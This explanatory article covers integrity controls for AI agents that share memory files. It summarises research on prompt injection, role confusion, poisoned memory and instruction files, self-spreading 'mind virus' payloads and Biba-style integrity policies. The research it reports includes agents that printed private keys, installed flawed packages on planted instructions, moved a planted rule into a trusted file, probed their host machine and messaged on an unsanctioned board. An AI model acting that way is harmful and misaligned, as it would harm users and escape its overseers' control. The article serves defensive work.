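# Integrity controls for information flow between AI agents that trust each other's output

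## What integrity means when agents read each other's output

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads text, requests an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Developers often divide a job among several agents, so that one searches for information, another keeps notes and a third acts on the notes. The agents communicate mostly through text in shared stores, meaning any file, database or message channel that one agent can write to and another can read.

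In computer security, integrity means protection against improper influence, so that only those authorized to influence a file or an action can do so. Agents put integrity at risk when they read each other's output, because text from a stranger's web page can pass into one agent's notes, and a second agent can then act on those notes as if the first had checked them. This influence of untrusted content on an agent or a data store that others trust is called contamination. Integrity controls are the rules and software checks that prevent contamination, or at least stop it before it does damage.

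### A team of four agents

Suppose the owner of a small software team runs four agents. A researcher agent reads the web and records what it finds. A note-keeper summarises the findings, a planner reads the notes and prepares the next release, and a release agent deploys the software. The owner gives every agent and every shared store an integrity level, a number that is higher the more the owner trusts it.

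| Integrity level | Shared stores | Agents that work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 3, owner-approved | Instructions file, release settings | Release agent |
| 2, internal | Team memory | Note-keeper, planner |
| 1, external | Findings file | Researcher |

Now suppose a web page contains the false claim that the team downloads its packages, the ready-made components that go into a release, from a certain server. The researcher copies the claim into the findings file. The note-keeper summarizes the day's findings and adds a line about the server to team memory. The planner, preparing a release, proposes that server as the package source. If no check stops this, the release agent installs whatever the server supplies, and the web page's author has chosen code that the team ships to its users.

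None of the four agents did anything outside its job, but the claim gained credibility as it passed between them. In the findings file it was a sentence from a web page, but in team memory it looks like something the team knows. This change in apparent origin is called laundering.

### How a harness assembles an agent's context

A language model works only from its training and its context, the text it is given. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds that context, stores the agent's memory and executes the tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI.

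Codex sends a list of items to OpenAI's server, and each message in the starting list has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The list starts with the system message, the tool definitions and the general instructions for the model. A developer message then describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may run commands. The next items are a message of standing instructions, which Codex collects from several sources, and a short description of the working directory. The last item is the request the person typed. The standing instructions and the typed request both have the role "user", so a line in an instruction file has the same nominal weight as a direct order from the person.

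When the model outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Text that a tool returned early on therefore stays in the model's input at every later step, until the conversation ends or the harness performs compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Before each model call, the server converts the list into one sequence of tokens, the integers that represent pieces of text.

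Some files enter this sequence automatically. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the coding agent Claude Code loads two kinds of file at the start of every session: instruction files that people write, and "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes. All working copies of a code repository on one machine share the notes, so a mistaken note from one session can reach every later one. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, loads files into the context on every turn. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists up to eight of them, including a long-term memory file, but the agents that OpenClaw starts for subtasks receive only two.

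*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw-type agents with classical computer systems and finds that the agents lack protections those systems have. An operating system keeps each process's memory separate, but in these agents, third-party add-ons, the user's prompt and the files the agent reads all share one context. At each startup, the harness also reloads memory and configuration files as authoritative without checking them for tampering.

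A written rule therefore has limited force. The team's owner might put "never change the package server without my approval" into the instructions file. The release agent would probably comply most of the time, but the rule is just another passage in the same stream of text as the planner's proposal. Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and OpenClaw says the safety text in its prompt is advisory. For hard limits, both direct users to settings that the software enforces whatever the model decides.

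### Why a colleague's note passes as legitimate

Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to upload a file of passwords. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an old kind of security fault, in which one channel carries both data and commands. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved it with queries whose structure the database sets before it reads the user's input. That solution depends on a formal grammar, and natural language has none that separates an instruction from a passage that merely contains one.

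The role tags are supposed to make up for this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise the tag. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation. The probe classified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. With every tag deleted, the figure was 83%. With the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

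So the model's internal representation of who was speaking followed the style of the text, with little influence from the tag. The same happened with user-sounding text inside a tool result, which in one model registered as user text at 87.6% and as tool output at 9.3%. Role confusion also affects behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues measured a success rate of 2% where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, they forged passages of reasoning to justify forbidden requests. Success fell from 61% to 10% when they rephrased the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic style while keeping the argument.

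These experiments covered the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool roles. None of these means "another agent", so a harness with only these roles has to label another agent's message with one of them. The experiments also did not include notes that agents write to each other, so applying their results to such notes is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. The note-keeper's summary sounds like a team member's work because a team member wrote it. Only the content comes from outside, so the planner has no false author to detect. And the planner's whole task is to act on what the notes contain.

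Narisetty and colleagues class the earlier outputs of other agents, and any memory that persists between sessions, as untrusted, along with web pages and email. That is a sensible assumption about what an attacker can reach, but it is too strict as a working rule for a team of agents because the planner would have nothing left to plan from. This is why there is a middle level between external and owner-approved.

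The false claim about the package server raises a further difficulty, because it contains no command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, separate injected instructions from what they call judgment manipulation, in which content misleads the agent without ordering it to do anything. They state the property an agent would need in order to resist it. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the data the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the decision it reaches. Let δ be inserted text that does not alter the correct answer. The agent's judgment has integrity if, for every such δ,

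*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ stands for the insertion. In the example, the query is where the packages come from. The owner's settings determine the correct answer, and a stranger's web page does not alter it, so a planner that switches servers after reading the note fails the condition.

This condition is demanding. Nobody can test every possible δ, and a planner that sees only the note has nothing to compare it with. A filter that looks for smuggled instructions may well not flag a plain statement of fact. Qu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL and Progent, two systems that restrict an agent's tool calls from outside the model, do not protect the model's judgment. These systems can still limit what a misled agent does.

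### Integrity, confidentiality and truth

Integrity concerns who may influence what, while confidentiality concerns who may learn what. The two often appear together, but a system can maintain one without the other.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on securing agents, gives an example of a pure confidentiality problem, in which nobody has manipulated anybody. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who has no right to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both messages may go only to people who could read both. Alex and Priya could read the first, and Alex and Marco the second, so the agent must not send the reply to Marco on its own. The package-server case is an integrity problem, because no secret escapes and all the harm comes from what a stranger was able to influence.

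Many real attacks combine failures of integrity and confidentiality. In another of Microsoft's examples, an outsider opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the request and posts the private material as a public comment. The outsider's influence on the agent is the integrity failure, and the disclosure is the confidentiality failure. The controls need separate labels for integrity and confidentiality, because a store that every agent may read may still need to block almost all of them from writing. For example, all four agents may safely read the team's release settings, but a researcher that works on the open web should not be allowed to change them.

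An integrity level reflects where content came from and who could have influenced it, not whether it is correct. If the web page had named the team's real package server, the finding would still belong at level 1. If the owner mistypes the server's address in the release settings, the mistyped address is still at level 3. Controls based on integrity will therefore hold back some correct findings and let some of the owner's mistakes through.

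Tracking where a passage came from is more practical than assessing whether it is true. A harness can record that a passage arrived through the web-reading tool because the harness executed the call. Deciding whether the passage is true takes judgment, and in a team of agents that judgment would usually come from another model reading the same misleading text. A correct finding can still move to a higher integrity level, but somebody with the authority to raise it has to decide to do so.

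### Why the check belongs outside the model

Developers commonly make the model itself safer in two ways. They can train it to ignore instructions in the content it reads, or they can put a detector in front of it, usually a smaller model that flags suspicious text. Both lower the attack success rate, the share of attack trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurs, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail.

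*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get round a model's restrictions. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, based largely on fixed collections of old attacks. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, the attack success rate against one specially trained model rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors worth having as one layer of defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attempts.

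Models have improved a good deal since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed attacks no longer work on frontier models and that recent Gemini models resist nearly all the attacks carried over from a public competition among human testers. Their automated attacker did much better in 100 simulated scenarios, where it tried to make a model perform a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. The most robust model they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% when it had up to 320.

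The 66% needs careful interpretation. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and a model might refuse a harmful action even if it performs a harmless one. Their attacker also received a score after every attempt, which someone writing a web page would not normally get from another party's planner. But the figure also depends heavily on the attacker. With attackers limited to 150 queries, Argon resisted three weaker Gemini models in every scenario, but its resistance rate fell to 87% when Argon itself was the attacker. A model that looks safe against current attackers may therefore not withstand later ones, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

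The alternative is a check in ordinary software that the model cannot bypass. In the scheme that Microsoft describes, a policy engine inspects the labels on the relevant data before each tool call, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. Persuasive text doesn't affect the decision, because it is based on labels that the attacker cannot alter. In the example, a proposal that rests on level 1 content cannot change level 3 release settings, even if nothing detects that the claim about the server is false. The principle is much older than language models, and Narisetty and colleagues trace it to classical computer security, including Biba's integrity rules.

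Narisetty and colleagues note that most reported successes for checks of this kind also come from tests against fixed sets of attacks, which had made earlier defences look stronger than they were. They therefore ran a small adaptive test on Progent, with a weak open model as the agent. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to get round it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They present this as a single data point and leave stronger, optimised attacks for later work.

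They also warn that every such scheme depends on somebody labeling the origin of content correctly. If a person pastes a stranger's text into a trusted channel, the label is wrong. An overlooked route can cause the same problem. If the researcher can write to a file that the release agent loads automatically, and that file carries level 3, the check will accept the web page's claim as the owner's own.

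## Listing what each agent can write and who trusts it

Integrity controls protect only the routes somebody has thought of, so the first step is to list the information flows. The owner lists every shared store and records who can write to it, who reads it, whether the harness loads it automatically, and what its readers can do. Autoloaded files, which the harness puts into an agent's context without being asked, matter more than ordinary files because no agent has to decide to open them. The owner then traces the reads and writes from each point where external content enters, such as a web page or an email, to any action with real consequences.

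The inventory should record every agent that *can* write to a store, which is often more agents than the owner intended. If all four agents in the example team run under one user account on one machine, and the researcher has a general tool for saving files, the researcher can write to the instructions file. This access is visible in the file permissions and the harness's tool settings, but not in the agents' written instructions.

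### The team's inventory

So far the team has four stores. Going through the agents one at a time adds a fifth, the message in which the planner sends its release plan to the release agent. The table applies to a team in which each agent has only the write access its job requires.

| Shared store and level | Who can write | Who reads | Loaded automatically? | What the readers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
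| Findings file, 1 | Researcher | Note-keeper | No | Write to team memory |
| Team memory, 2 | Note-keeper | Planner | Yes | Send a release plan |
| Release plan, 2 | Planner | Release agent | Yes, on delivery | Change release settings, deploy software |
| Release settings, 3 | Owner, release agent | All four agents | Yes, for the release agent | Install packages from the listed server |
| Instructions file, 3 | Owner | All four agents | Yes | Everything listed above |

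Together, the rows form a path from the findings file through team memory and the release plan to the release settings. The false claim about the package server could therefore reach the release settings, even though the researcher cannot write to team memory, the release plan or the settings directly. Someone who reviewed the permissions one by one would probably approve them all, because each row looks reasonable on its own.

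One can find such paths by drawing an arrow from store *s* to store *t* whenever some agent reads *s* and can write to *t*. External content can reach any store at the end of a chain of arrows that begins with it, which in this team means every store except the instructions file. The arrows from a lower level to a higher one need the closest attention. The path from the web has two of them, one from the findings file to team memory and one from the release plan to the release settings.

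An arrow means only that influence is possible. The note-keeper, for example, might well leave the claim about the package server out of its summary. The drawing also shows what a small change in permissions would do. If the owner let the planner correct mistakes in the instructions file, that would add an arrow from team memory to a file that all four agents load, though the change may seem harmless because the planner is an internal agent. It would also create a loop, because the researcher reads the instructions file and writes the findings that feed team memory. If the owner then cleaned one contaminated store, the others could contaminate it again.

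### What real harnesses load

A real harness has far more than five stores, and its documentation may not list them all. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. They call anything that supplies text to the model's input a "context source", and they record the role under which the text enters and its scope (one session, one project or all of a user's projects). Their AI-assisted tool read each harness's source code and proposed a list of sources. It then planted a random string in each source and checked whether the string appeared in the requests the harness sent to the model.

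The tool confirmed 282 sources, from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw. Only 68 were memory and instruction files, which an owner would probably think of first. Another 97 were in configuration files, 79 came from add-ons such as skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks), and 38 came from the agent's surroundings. For example, the version of Claude Code in the study put the five most recent commit messages into the system role. These are short notes that programmers attach to code changes, and a stranger who submits a change to a project also writes its message. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline loaded the names of files in the working directory.

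Of the 282 sources, 183 entered in the system role, which ranks highest. A file's role can also depend on the harness. A project's `AGENTS.md` file has the user role in Codex but the system role in OpenClaw and several others, so an owner who moves a project between harnesses may raise the rank of its files without noticing.

The next table lists some of the main autoloaded files. It combines the catalogue from Li and colleagues with *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code that describes which of these files the agents write for themselves.

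| File | Harness | Who normally writes it | When and how it loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` | Claude Code | People | At the start, and when the agent works in a directory that contains one; user role |
| `MEMORY.md` (auto memory) | Claude Code | The agent | At the start of each session |
| `AGENTS.md` | Codex | People | At the start; user role |
| Memory summary | Codex | The agent, from past sessions | At the start, in every project |
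| `GEMINI.md` | Gemini CLI | People and the agent | At the start and after each saved memory; usually system role |
| `.clinerules` | Cline | People and the agent | Again at every model call; system role |
| `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `TOOLS.md` | OpenClaw | People and the agent | On every turn; system role |
| Dated memory notes | OpenClaw | The agent | User role |

An agent with a general file-writing tool may be able to change files that people normally write. Configuration files also belong in the inventory, even if the model never reads them, because they can determine which other files the harness loads and which commands it runs. Li and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 agents could change their own configuration when running in a mode that does not ask the user to approve each step, while Claude Code and Aider still asked for approval.

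Within each harness, the researchers then paired every source with every other source that had a higher role or a wider scope, which gave 1,761 candidate paths. For each path, they put an instruction in the lower source and ran the agent to see whether it copied the text into the higher one. They then deleted the original instruction and gave the agent an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the text reached the higher source on 1,315 paths, and on 1,034 of those the agent also carried out the harmless test action. These paths are all within a single agent's harness. A team of agents has these paths plus the ones between its members.

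A full inventory takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours cataloguing two harnesses by hand, and their tool missed 2 of the 30 sources they had found in Codex and 4 of the 42 in Gemini CLI. Inventories also go out of date, so each should state which version of the harness it describes. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have all released changes in response to the study. The researchers want vendors to publish a list of context sources with each product. In the meantime, an owner can use their test, which is to put a different random string in each file and search the agents' logged requests for it. Reading one complete request and tracing each passage to its source will catch some of the files that nobody thought to mark.

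### How far an idea travels between agents

The inventory shows where content could go. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how readily agents pass content on. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it transmit it to others.

In their first experiment, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. Five were ordinary agents that took tasks from a queue, shared a set of files, sent each other messages and kept a memory file. The sixth had a system prompt that contained the idea and inclined the agent to spread it, and its only tool was direct messaging. It could write to all five others in the fully connected layout, but to only one in the "separate" layout, and that one could write to the rest.

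The researchers developed these prompts by having a language model rewrite them over several generations and keeping the ones that spread best. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for AI welfare, were fairly harmless. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

At the end of each run, every ordinary agent received an alert that its context was about to be wiped and that it should record what was important to it. Another model read the memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which required clear advocacy of the idea, counted as infection. This threshold is strict, but the score measures what an agent records for its future self, which can differ from how the agent acts. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, did not record the AI welfare idea, apparently because it had trouble using its memory file at all.

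The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. The harmless ideas spread much more widely across models. Infected agents often dropped their coding work, but seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 AI supremacy trials with Gemini 3 Flash, the agents probed the cloud machine they were running on.

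Few agents became infected in the separate layout, because the idea usually failed to get past the agent in the middle. The example team has a similar layout, since only the researcher uses the web. This is only partly reassuring, because the middle agent in the experiment could ignore a strange message and keep coding, while the note-keeper's job is to pass on what the researcher sends.

The second set of experiments tested longer chains. Two agents, each on its own machine, met for ten turns each. The harness then wiped their contexts, so the idea survived only if the new carrier had saved it to a file. Each carrier then met agents that had not yet encountered the idea. If a meeting infects the other agent with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents.

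Beliefs tended to change as they spread, because each agent restated them in its own words. After several meetings, one message about AI's dependence on American technology had become a remark about the Linux machines the agents ran on. Versions that told each agent to copy the text word for word lasted better. The researchers also bred four payloads that asked for an action, ranging from saving an advertisement in a file to deleting the user's files. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with little loss from one meeting to the next.

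Where an agent saved the text made a large difference. Each agent had an identity file, modelled on OpenClaw's `SOUL.md`, which the harness inserted into the system prompt. Agents could also save text in files that the harness did not load.

| Where the carrier kept the text | Share of carriers | Infected the next agent | Failed because the carrier did not pass it on | Failed because the recipient did not take it up |
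|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The 55% and 17% are the rates at which carriers infected the next agent, not how easily each kind of file becomes infected. Most of the gap comes from carriers that never tried to infect another agent. When the text was not in the system prompt, an agent starting a new session often overlooked or dismissed it. Among carriers that tried, the success rates were much closer, at roughly 71% and 55%. The comparison was not controlled, since the agents chose where to save the text and a more reluctant agent may have preferred a side file. Even so, it supports treating any file that an agent can write and the harness autoloads as one of the riskiest entries in the inventory.

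Resistance to one payload did not carry over to others. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in both settings and deleted the text from its own identity file. Agents with no task and an empty identity file were the easiest to infect, while agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on.

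Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present danger limited. On a local imitation of a social network for agents, no idea spread past the first agent by persuasion alone. They also searched a large collection of posts from Moltbook, a real network of this kind, and found several attempts but no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent. In a separate study, researchers built a worm that spreads through OpenClaw agents, partly through malicious skills.

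### Whether a warning is enough

The most effective defence in these experiments was a short paragraph at the end of the identity file, with a warning that self-spreading ideas exist and an instruction to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. With this warning, the action payloads stopped spreading. The researchers then bred new payloads for 15 generations against warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 candidates got beyond the first agent. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to clean up its own identity file.

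Adding a paragraph takes almost no effort, so the owner of any team of agents should add one. It worked far better than most defences do and did not require an inventory, so it might seem to make structural controls, such as write restrictions and labels, unnecessary.

But the warning works because it describes a recognisable feature of these payloads. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that every successful payload they could produce had to contain an open request to be passed on. The false claim about the package server contains no such request, and a team organised to relay information spreads it anyway.

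A warning can also stop an attack from spreading without stopping the harm. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action and refused only to pass the request on. That would count as a success in a study of contagion, but a single compliant release agent is enough to ship the attacker's code. The tests against the warning were encouraging, but they covered only one model and one search method. Earlier defences against prompt injection also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with better methods.

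A more basic problem with relying on the warning alone is that, in the experiment, it was stored in the identity file, which the agents had a tool to rewrite. Anything that could persuade an agent to edit that file could remove the warning. Keeping the warning in place requires a structural control that restricts who can write to the file.

### What happens once a memory file is poisoned

The agents in the mind-virus experiments had to be talked into saving the text. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, began one step later, with the malicious text already in the files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Claude Code with two models and Codex with two others. Each of three planted rules went into the file where it would look most natural:

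- a rule in the autoloaded instruction file told the agent to add code that printed the user's private login key;
- a rule in a file of coding preferences told it to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws;
- a rule in a file of general behaviour told it to recommend a particular credit card.

The harness did not load the last two files automatically, but the instruction file contained an instruction for the agent to read them. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded how often it followed the planted rule in ten trials of each combination.

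| Model | Print the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The package column is closest to the example team's problem. Claude Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but it installed the flawed package in nine of ten trials, presumably because a pinned package version looks like ordinary project housekeeping. A claim about which server the team uses would look just as ordinary. GPT-5.2's score of zero is misleading because it accepted the rule but did not run the installation. In one case it moved the rule into `AGENTS.md`, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package. The rule had entered through a less trusted file, but after the move it would load automatically in every later session.

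Each rule had its own file, so the results don't distinguish the file's effect from the rule's. But they show that leaving a file out of the autoloaded set offers little protection if an autoloaded file contains an instruction to read it. Such files should therefore be marked "loaded by reference" in the inventory and treated almost as seriously as autoloaded ones.

Refusing a rule did not remove it either. In a longer test, the researchers ran an attack session, then an unrelated session, then the same attack again. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the planted rules in only 27% of attack sessions on average, but the rules were still in the files at the end of 97% of the sequences. The model often recognised the problem and told the user, but did not delete the text. If a weaker model takes over the next session, perhaps because the user is low on credit, the rule will still be there. Notes in the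 agent's own memory can last just as long. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files until the user or the agent removes them.

How easily outside content gets into these files is much less certain. Gadgil and colleagues report that it is difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory from outside, but they base this on an informal first attempt without measurements. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that it may be easier. In their tests of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the planted instruction reached the higher source on 36 of 51 paths. The two findings may be compatible, since the lower sources in those tests included project files and add-ons as well as outside text, and the models differed. Until someone measures the same route under the same conditions, an owner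 would be unwise to assume that an agent's memory is hard to overwrite from outside.

### Stores that nobody meant to share

Agents can also communicate through places that nobody set up for the purpose, such as program code. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the private-key attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, its success rate rose from 60% in the first attack session to 100% in the second. They attribute the rise to the code file the agent had written in the first session. The agent found the key-printing lines already there, which made it less suspicious of adding them again. Code written by another agent can presumably have the same effect.

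Some of the infected agents in the coding team wrote to the shared command-line startup file, which runs whenever someone opens a new session. Temporary folders, log files, task comments and code branch names are other likely channels. Banning communication between agents may not stop it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

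Software installers are easy to miss because they are not agents. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's memory files and settings, affecting every project on the machine. Anthropic has since closed that route. In the example team, the release agent installs packages, and a package's installer can usually write wherever the agent that runs it can. If the release agent's account has write access to the instructions file, the attacker's server can change that file, the one store that seemed out of reach, and all four agents will load the changed version.

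The inventory therefore needs to be checked against what the agents actually do. The owner can run the team on a few ordinary jobs, record every file change and message, and compare the record with the table. This can reveal stores that the table omits and writers with permissions that nobody meant to grant.

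## Choosing an integrity policy: Biba's rules and the alternatives

An integrity policy determines whether the harness allows each read and write in the inventory, and what happens to the integrity levels afterwards. The classical policies come from *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report that Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted a computer that people with different clearances could share. Earlier work had dealt with who could read secrets, but Biba was concerned with sabotage. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Almost anyone could safely read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

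Biba distinguished direct attacks, which he compared to assaulting a person with a knife, from indirect ones, which he compared to poisoning the person's food. If the researcher overwrote the release settings, that would be a direct attack on the example team. The false claim about the package server is closer to an indirect attack. Biba pointed out that stopping an indirect attack requires knowing, at each access, where the information originally came from and what path it took.

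### Strict integrity

Let *i*(*s*) be the level of a subject *s*, which here is an agent, and *i*(*o*) the level of an object *o*, which here is a shared store. Biba's strict integrity policy has three rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*);
- *s* may write to *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*);
- *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂, which includes sending it a message, only if *i*(*s*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*₁).

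An agent therefore reads at its own level or above and writes at its own level or below. The guarantee that follows is easy to prove. Suppose content passes along a chain in which agent *s*ₖ reads store *o*ₖ and writes to store *o*ₖ₊₁. The write rule and the read rule together give

*i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ),

so the level can never rise from one store to the next. Content that starts at level 1 cannot reach a store above level 1, however many agents handle it. The proof does not assume that the agents are careful or even honest, which makes the policy attractive for language models. It does assume that the harness checks every access and that the owner assigned the levels correctly.

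In the example team, the note-keeper works at level 2 and the findings file is at level 1. Reading the file would require 2 ≤ 1, so the harness blocks the read. The false claim stays in the findings file, but so does everything useful that the researcher found. The release agent, at level 3, cannot read a release plan at level 2 either, and the planner may not send it one. Strict integrity removes both upward arrows in the team's inventory, and the team loses most of its usefulness as a result.

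Giving the note-keeper a different level would not help. It would need a level of at most 1 to read the findings file and at least 2 to write to team memory, so no level would allow both. The owner would have to read the findings and copy the useful ones into team memory by hand.

### Policies that let the agent read

Biba also described looser policies, which let an agent read anything. The low-water-mark policy for subjects lowers the agent's level instead of refusing the read. After *s* reads *o*, its new level is

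*i*′(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

The rules on writing and invoking stay the same. The note-keeper can now read the findings, but doing so lowers its level to min(2, 1) = 1. The harness then blocks it from writing to team memory, so the claim gets no further than the note-keeper's context. If the release agent fetches a level 2 plan, its level falls to 2 and it can no longer change the release settings.

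The order of work now matters. A note-keeper can save a correction to team memory and then open the findings file, but if it opens the file first, the save fails. Biba remarked that a subject could inadvertently sabotage its own work this way, and that the only recovery was to reinitialize it. For an agent, that means a new session with an empty context. Compaction is not enough, because the summary derives from what the agent has already read. A new session doesn't help if the harness immediately loads a level 1 memory file into it.

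The low-water-mark policy for objects refuses nothing. Reading lowers the agent as before, and writing lowers the store:

*i*′(*o*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

The note-keeper falls to level 1 when it reads the findings, and team memory falls to level 1 when the note-keeper writes to it. The planner, the release plan, the release agent and the release settings then fall to level 1 in turn. The false server address still reaches the settings, but the settings are now marked level 1. Biba thought this policy unsuitable for a computer system because it makes improper changes visible without preventing them. The policy is more useful if the harness also refuses to install packages from settings below level 3. Microsoft's scheme, described earlier, works in much the same way.

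The damage also depends on what counts as an object. If team memory is a single object, one sentence from the web lowers the integrity level of the whole store, but if each entry is an object, only the new entry gets the lower level. The harness must be able to enforce the owner's choice. As the MITRE report explains, a mechanism that controls access only to whole files cannot enforce a policy about parts of a file.

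Biba's ring policy keeps all levels fixed and drops the restriction on reading, which leaves the rule for writing,

*i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*),

and the same rule for invoking. The note-keeper reads the findings, stays at level 2 and writes the claim to team memory. The planner copies it into the release plan. The release agent reads the plan, stays at level 3 and changes the settings. Every write is legal, and nothing in the labels shows that a stranger supplied the address. The ring policy still stops direct attacks, since the researcher cannot write to team memory and the planner cannot edit the release settings.

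| Policy | How far the false claim gets | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Findings file | The note-keeper cannot read the findings |
| Low-water mark, subjects | Note-keeper's context | The note-keeper cannot write to team memory until it restarts |
| Low-water mark, objects | Release settings, now at level 1 | Every agent, and every store the agents write to, falls to level 1 |
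| Ring | Release settings, still at level 3 | Nothing |

Under the ring policy, each program must validate what it reads. Biba's programmers could at least try to verify that a program did so. An agent would rely on the model's own judgment to validate its input, and adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated that judgment.

Biba recommended strict integrity because it gave the most protection that was practical and was fairly easy to understand. He suggested the ring policy where strict integrity proved too cumbersome. For harmless environments, he offered an audit version of the low-water mark, which computes the same minimums as a separate "corruption level" but blocks nothing, so it cannot prevent contamination. Auditing is still an easy way to try out a policy. An owner could run the team for a week with auditing alone and count how many ordinary operations a stricter policy would have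 refused.

### What happened when Linux demoted running programs

Biba advised against the low-water mark for subjects because programs whose access keeps changing are awkward to write. Twenty-four years later, *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) described a Linux module built on that policy. Earlier projects had added strong mandatory controls to Unix systems, but few people had adopted them. Fraser thought this was probably because users had to put up with incompatible software, extra administration or changed habits. LOMAC was designed to be largely invisible and to need no site-specific configuration.

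This policy has two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, while users' files, downloads and programs that use the network are low. A file's level never changes. A high-level process that reads a low-level file becomes low until it exits, and any process it starts afterwards also starts low. The same rule makes sense for an agent that starts other agents, because otherwise a demoted agent could start a high-level agent to write on its behalf.

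Putting every file at the high level would protect the most but cause many applications to fail, while putting them all at the low level would avoid those failures but offer no protection. Fraser compromised by dividing the files close to the existing boundary between the administrator's files and those of ordinary users. Most of the writes that LOMAC refused would have failed anyway, so users had little reason to notice. The owner of a team of agents can similarly base the levels on the existing division between the agents' jobs.

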